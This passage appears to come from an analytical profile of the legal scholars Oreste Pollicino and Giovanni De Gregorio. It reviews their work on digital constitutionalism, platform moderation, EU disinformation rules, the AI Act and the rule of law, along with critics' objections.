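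According to his CV, Pollicino joined the economic development ministry's group of experts on a national AI strategy in 2019. The group's proposals came out in 2020. The strategy the government adopted in November 2021 was a separate document, which the same ministry prepared with the university and research ministry and the minister for technological innovation.

His most recent advisory post is at the National Cybersecurity Agency. His MediaLaws profile mentions the post but does not give a date or describe his duties. Italy created the agency in 2021 to protect public bodies and essential services from cyberattacks. A 2025 national law also made it one of the two authorities that apply the AI Act in Italy, with powers to inspect and penalise.

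## Joint work with Giovanni De Gregorio and views on regulating AI

Giovanni De Gregorio, a specialist in European and constitutional law, has worked with Pollicino on many of his recent publications about platforms and AI. He is Vice-Dean and holds the PLMJ Chair in Law and Technology at Católica, the Catholic university in Lisbon, according to Católica Global School of Law's *Giovanni De Gregorio* profile. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, set up the chair with a grant.

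De Gregorio took his doctorate at the University of Milano-Bicocca under Giulio Enea Vigevani, a co-founder of MediaLaws. According to his University of Oxford profile, his thesis was about large technology companies that set their own standards for protecting rights, and European constitutional law as a response to them. Pollicino mentored him at Bocconi, where De Gregorio has been an academic fellow since 2017. Pollicino's 2024 CV lists him among his former pre-doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. De Gregorio then held a postdoctoral post at Oxford before moving to Lisbon. He is also deputy editor-in-chief of MediaLaws and was on the honest broker's team for the 2022 disinformation code.

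De Gregorio's best-known work is *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2022), on how European constitutional law can protect rights and democratic values against the power of platforms. Pollicino wrote the foreword, where he praises the book for freeing the debate on law and technology from the dominance of "technocrats, privacy and intellectual property lawyers".

### The joint publications

In their early joint work, Pollicino and De Gregorio returned to Google's claim, made in its defence in the Google–Vividown case, that it was only a host. In *A constitutional-driven change of heart* (2019), they argued that this picture of a passive host had become harder to sustain because platforms now used AI to manage their users' content. EU policy had at first mainly protected new services from heavy duties to monitor and remove material, but it was now starting to regulate how they managed content.

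In 2021, Pollicino and De Gregorio published two edited books, one on blockchain and public law and the other on how data mining and automated decisions affect fundamental rights. They edited the second, *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, with four colleagues and wrote its opening chapter. They also wrote a 2022 textbook on internet law with Marco Bassini.

Their largest project is *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, edited with Peggy Valcke. Pollicino's Bocconi profile dates it too early, to 2023. The online edition began on 19 September 2024, according to the citation for one of its chapters, Biber's *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2025). The publisher adds chapters to that edition as they pass review, and Católica's profile still lists the handbook as forthcoming.

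### What digital constitutionalism means

In a short post for the Socio-Legal Studies Association, *Digital Constitutionalism* (2024), De Gregorio and Pollicino define digital constitutionalism as setting out limits on the exercise of power in a networked society, particularly to protect fundamental rights. They want to apply old constitutional principles to companies that now do some of the work of public authorities, such as regulating speech and settling disputes, rather than create a new kind of constitution.

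*Constitutional Law in the Algorithmic Society*, Pollicino and De Gregorio's opening chapter in the 2021 volume, discusses how constitutional law could apply to such companies. De Gregorio, who wrote this part, sees two ways. The first is for constitutional law to bind platforms directly, so that a banned user could sue for a breach of free expression, much as a banned newspaper can sue the state. The second is for the state to accept a duty to regulate platforms, in which case the user would rely on an ordinary statute. The EU has mostly taken the second approach.

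The chapter also argues that courts can take years, so a politician whose account disappears a week before an election gains little from winning the case after it.

Pollicino's part of the chapter deals with automated moderation. When a company uses software to decide which posts break its platform's rules, it also decides in practice how far users' freedom of expression extends there, and so sets a private standard for a constitutional right. Users cannot easily predict how the software will apply that standard and may never learn why a decision went against them.

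According to both scholars, European courts responded first. In *Google Spain* in 2014, for example, the Court of Justice had only a 1995 data protection directive, written before Google existed, and interpreted it broadly enough to cover a search engine. Legislation followed, with the GDPR in 2016, a regulation on terrorist content in 2021 and the Digital Services Act in 2022. De Gregorio's *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union* (2020) describes the whole period as a move from a liberal economic policy to a constitutional one.

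*Google Spain* also complicates this history. The ruling limited Google's power over people's reputations, but it gave the company a new legal duty to decide each removal request in the first instance, a role close to that of a judge.

### Pollicino on power and procedure

Pollicino's 2021 book, *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet*, is about the courts, which took the lead in the first half of this history. His later writing is more about what legislation should do.

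Constitutional lawyers call the relationship between a state and a citizen vertical and the relationship between two private parties horizontal. In *The Geometry of Digital Sovereignty*, Pollicino calls the power of platform owners "paraconstitutional". Their relationship with users is horizontal, yet they have a kind of authority that lawyers used to expect only in a vertical one. He developed the idea in *Potere digitale* ("Digital power"), a long entry for the *Enciclopedia del diritto*, and in *The quadrangular shape of the geometry of digital power(s)*, both from 2023. The four sides of the quadrangle are space, values, private actors and constitutional remedies, and he compares Europe and the United States on each. The United States has kept Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. He argues that Europe is moving towards a "procedural"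 digital constitutionalism.

A procedural safeguard controls how someone makes a decision but not what they decide. Suppose a platform deletes a doctor's video about the side effects of a vaccine as disinformation. A substantive rule might forbid platforms to delete doctors' medical opinions. The Digital Services Act has no such rule, but it requires the platform to tell the doctor which of its terms the video broke, what facts the platform relied on and whether software made the decision. Except on the smallest platforms, the doctor then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the complaint to software alone. After that, the doctor can go to an independent dispute body or to court.

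Procedural rules suit the EU because its member states disagree about what people may say. Germany bans some speech that other countries allow, but all of them can accept that platforms should give users reasons for removing their posts. But a platform with harsh or foolish rules can follow every required step and still delete a user's video. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring platforms to take account of fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, though it gives little guidance on how much weight each right should have.

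### Disinformation and AI

In *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *German Law Journal*, De Gregorio and Pollicino ask how a democracy can act against disinformation without giving up free expression. Their answer builds on Pollicino's "third way". They contrast it with self-regulation and with the methods of illiberal governments, which have made false statements a crime or shut down the internet. They argue that the EU regulates how false material spreads and mostly leaves the material itself alone.

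They divide the EU's approach into a "hard way" of binding laws and a "soft way" of codes, mainly the 2022 disinformation code. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both belong to the hard way but treat risk differently. The Digital Services Act leaves very large platforms to identify their own risks at least once a year and to choose the remedies. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into categories in advance. It bans some manipulative systems and classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but not software that only helps a campaign with its logistics.

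One of their examples is a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, apparently calling for Armistice Day to be postponed in favour of a pro-Palestinian march. If someone faked a similar clip of a mayor in the EU, the AI Act would require the company behind the AI tool to make sure that its output carried a machine-readable mark, and whoever used the tool to disclose that the clip was artificial. The Digital Services Act would require very large platforms to consider whether their recommendations help such clips to spread, and to act if they do. Neither law requires a clip to be removed simply because it is false.

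This seems a sensible division of labour, but it has an obvious gap. Someone who fakes a mayor's voice to swing an election won't label the recording, and may well use a tool that leaves no mark. The platform's duties therefore matter most in the worst cases, and those duties are the least precise. (De Gregorio has since worked on the labelling side as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI-generated content.)

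De Gregorio and Pollicino conclude in the article that the European model depends on trust and cooperation between regulators and companies. They acknowledge that vague duties can leave companies with regulatory power and little legal certainty, and that close cooperation can lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. They propose keeping the process open to other groups and insisting on accountability, but give little detail about how to do so.

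They also call the EU's model unique in the world, which is harder to accept. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also relies on risk assessments and codes of practice, although it mainly covers illegal material and harm to children. As a study of legal texts, the article usefully shows how the rules fit together, but it cannot show that Europeans see less disinformation because of them. Both authors had helped to negotiate the 2022 code, which they describe favourably. The article declares no competing interests.

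### Objections to digital constitutionalism

Some scholars doubt that the term "digital constitutionalism" has a definite meaning. In the title of a 2023 article on its "normative coherence", Róisín Costello asks whether it is a *faux ami*, a word that looks familiar but misleads. Pollicino discussed the term's meaning the same year in an article whose title translates as "What we talk about when we talk about digital constitutionalism", published in the Italian constitutional law journal *Quaderni costituzionali*.

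The definition that he and De Gregorio gave in 2024 answers part of this objection. It specifies a subject, power in a networked society, and an aim, limiting that power to protect people's rights. But it doesn't specify which rules fall outside it. They count the Digital Markets Act, which is largely about fair competition, as part of the same development as the GDPR. If a competition law counts, it is hard to see which rules for technology companies would not, and calling those rules "constitutional" then adds little to calling them "regulatory".

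A second objection is about legitimacy. A constitution limits power, but it also implies that whoever holds the power is entitled to it. If lawyers describe a platform's rules and appeals in constitutional language, they may make the company look like a rightful government of its users. Petros Terzis's *Against Digital Constitutionalism* points out that scholars in the field do more than describe events. They see a "constitutional crisis" and want to arrange legal relationships in response, so it is fair to ask what those arrangements would entrench.

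De Gregorio and Pollicino can reply that they treat corporate power as a threat and want checks and balances against companies as well as states. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of defending the platforms, but it does not fully meet the objection, because a right to reasons and an appeal assumes that the platform will keep making the decisions. They concede this in the *German Law Journal*, where they write that the Digital Services Act "indirectly recognizes a critical role" for platforms in enforcing their own standards. A critic who wants smaller or publicly owned platforms will not find a proposal for them in this work.

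The third objection comes from a rival theory. Angelo Golia's *Critique of digital constitutionalism* argues that scholars in the field assume Western liberal constitutionalism is good and try to bring its principles into the digital world. In Golia's view, they should first question its assumptions, such as the sharp line between public and private and the focus on political power. De Gregorio and Pollicino do question the line between public and private, but they say they want to reinterpret modern constitutionalism, not overhaul it, so they disagree with Golia on the main point. Their Oxford handbook nevertheless includes a chapter by Golia and Teubner, *Societal Constitutionalism* (2025), on what that theory can add to digital constitutionalism and where the two still differ.

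### AI and the rule of law

Pollicino has increasingly turned to AI itself. In 2024 he published the book *AI and Democracy* with his doctoral student Pietro Dunn. His fullest recent statement on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2026), published in *Rivista di Diritti Comparati*, one of the journals he helps run.

The article's main claim is that the EU has regulated AI by reacting to scandals, and that this approach will work less well as systems become more autonomous. One example is COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending that disproportionately rated black defendants as high-risk. Another is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of social media images and was fined €20 million by the Italian data protection authority.

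His third example is the same authority's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023. Pollicino calls it a watershed that forced OpenAI to improve its privacy safeguards and directly influenced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. This probably overstates the ban's influence on the Act, since EU governments had already proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022. In the *German Law Journal*, he and De Gregorio had used the ban to illustrate reactive and "potentially disproportionate" measures that more dialogue might avoid. The two judgments are compatible if the ban was crude but effective, which would support his case for acting earlier.

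Acting earlier means putting legal duties on the design of a system and on its whole working life. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score produced by an outside agency's software can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines whether an applicant gets a loan, even when a bank employee formally refuses it. The applicant then gets the protection that the GDPR attaches to such decisions. Pollicino wants courts to reason this way generally, and not to treat a human supervisor as a safeguard if that person lacks the training or authority to overrule the software.

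He would also require developers to document what a system is for and keep records that let a court reconstruct its decisions. Where responsibility is unclear, the burden of proof might fall on those who build or use the system. He writes that systemic risks need enforceable public law and should not be treated as "a voluntary compliance exercise". This is firmer than the language of trust in his article with De Gregorio, although both articles accept a mix of law and cooperation.

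The hardest part of the proposal is the duty to give reasons. Pollicino wants explanations that an ordinary person can understand and challenge, but he accepts that the workings of modern AI are hard to translate faithfully into reasons the law recognises. If so, an explanation may be clear because it leaves out what the system did. He sees that companies may produce formal accounts that explain nothing, but he offers no test for telling a true account from a plausible one. Without one, his proposals on record-keeping and the burden of proof look more practical, since a court can apply them without understanding the model.

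Pollicino also worries that AI summaries at the top of search results make people less likely to open the sources, which gives a private company more control over what the public reads. He cites an October 2025 complaint to AGCOM in which Italian newspaper publishers called Google's summaries a "traffic killer". He was himself president of a publisher, Class Editori, by the time the article came out.

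The article does not discuss the changes to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which included later deadlines for high-risk systems. It covers AI agents, but the harms it discusses are mostly unexplained decisions and a narrower public debate. Loss of human control over very advanced AI, which dominates much of the discussion of frontier models, plays little part in it. Pollicino leaves open whether the AI Act will restore people's ability to challenge power or become a paperwork exercise. He thinks this depends on how much expertise the regulators have and how boldly the courts interpret the law.

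### Newspaper columns

Pollicino writes for a wider audience in Il Sole 24 Ore, where several of his columns in autumn 2025 dealt with the balance between regulation and innovation. One, on 1 October, had a headline about the need to welcome innovation while stopping it from eroding the foundations of shared life. A week later he began another by recalling the early internet as a story of freedom, and wrote that a few private companies now decide who speaks and who disappears.

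On 16 September 2025 he called Italy's AI bill a decisive step towards national legislation. Parliament passed it the next day. In October he discussed EU strategy, starting from a European Parliament research paper on making Europe an "AI continent". He saw the EU as swinging between its power as a regulator and its wish to compete globally.

In May 2026 Pollicino welcomed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He wrote that it had the rare merit of neither reducing AI to a technical question nor leaving it entirely to the language of regulation. For Pollicino, the deeper question AI raises is how to define what is human.
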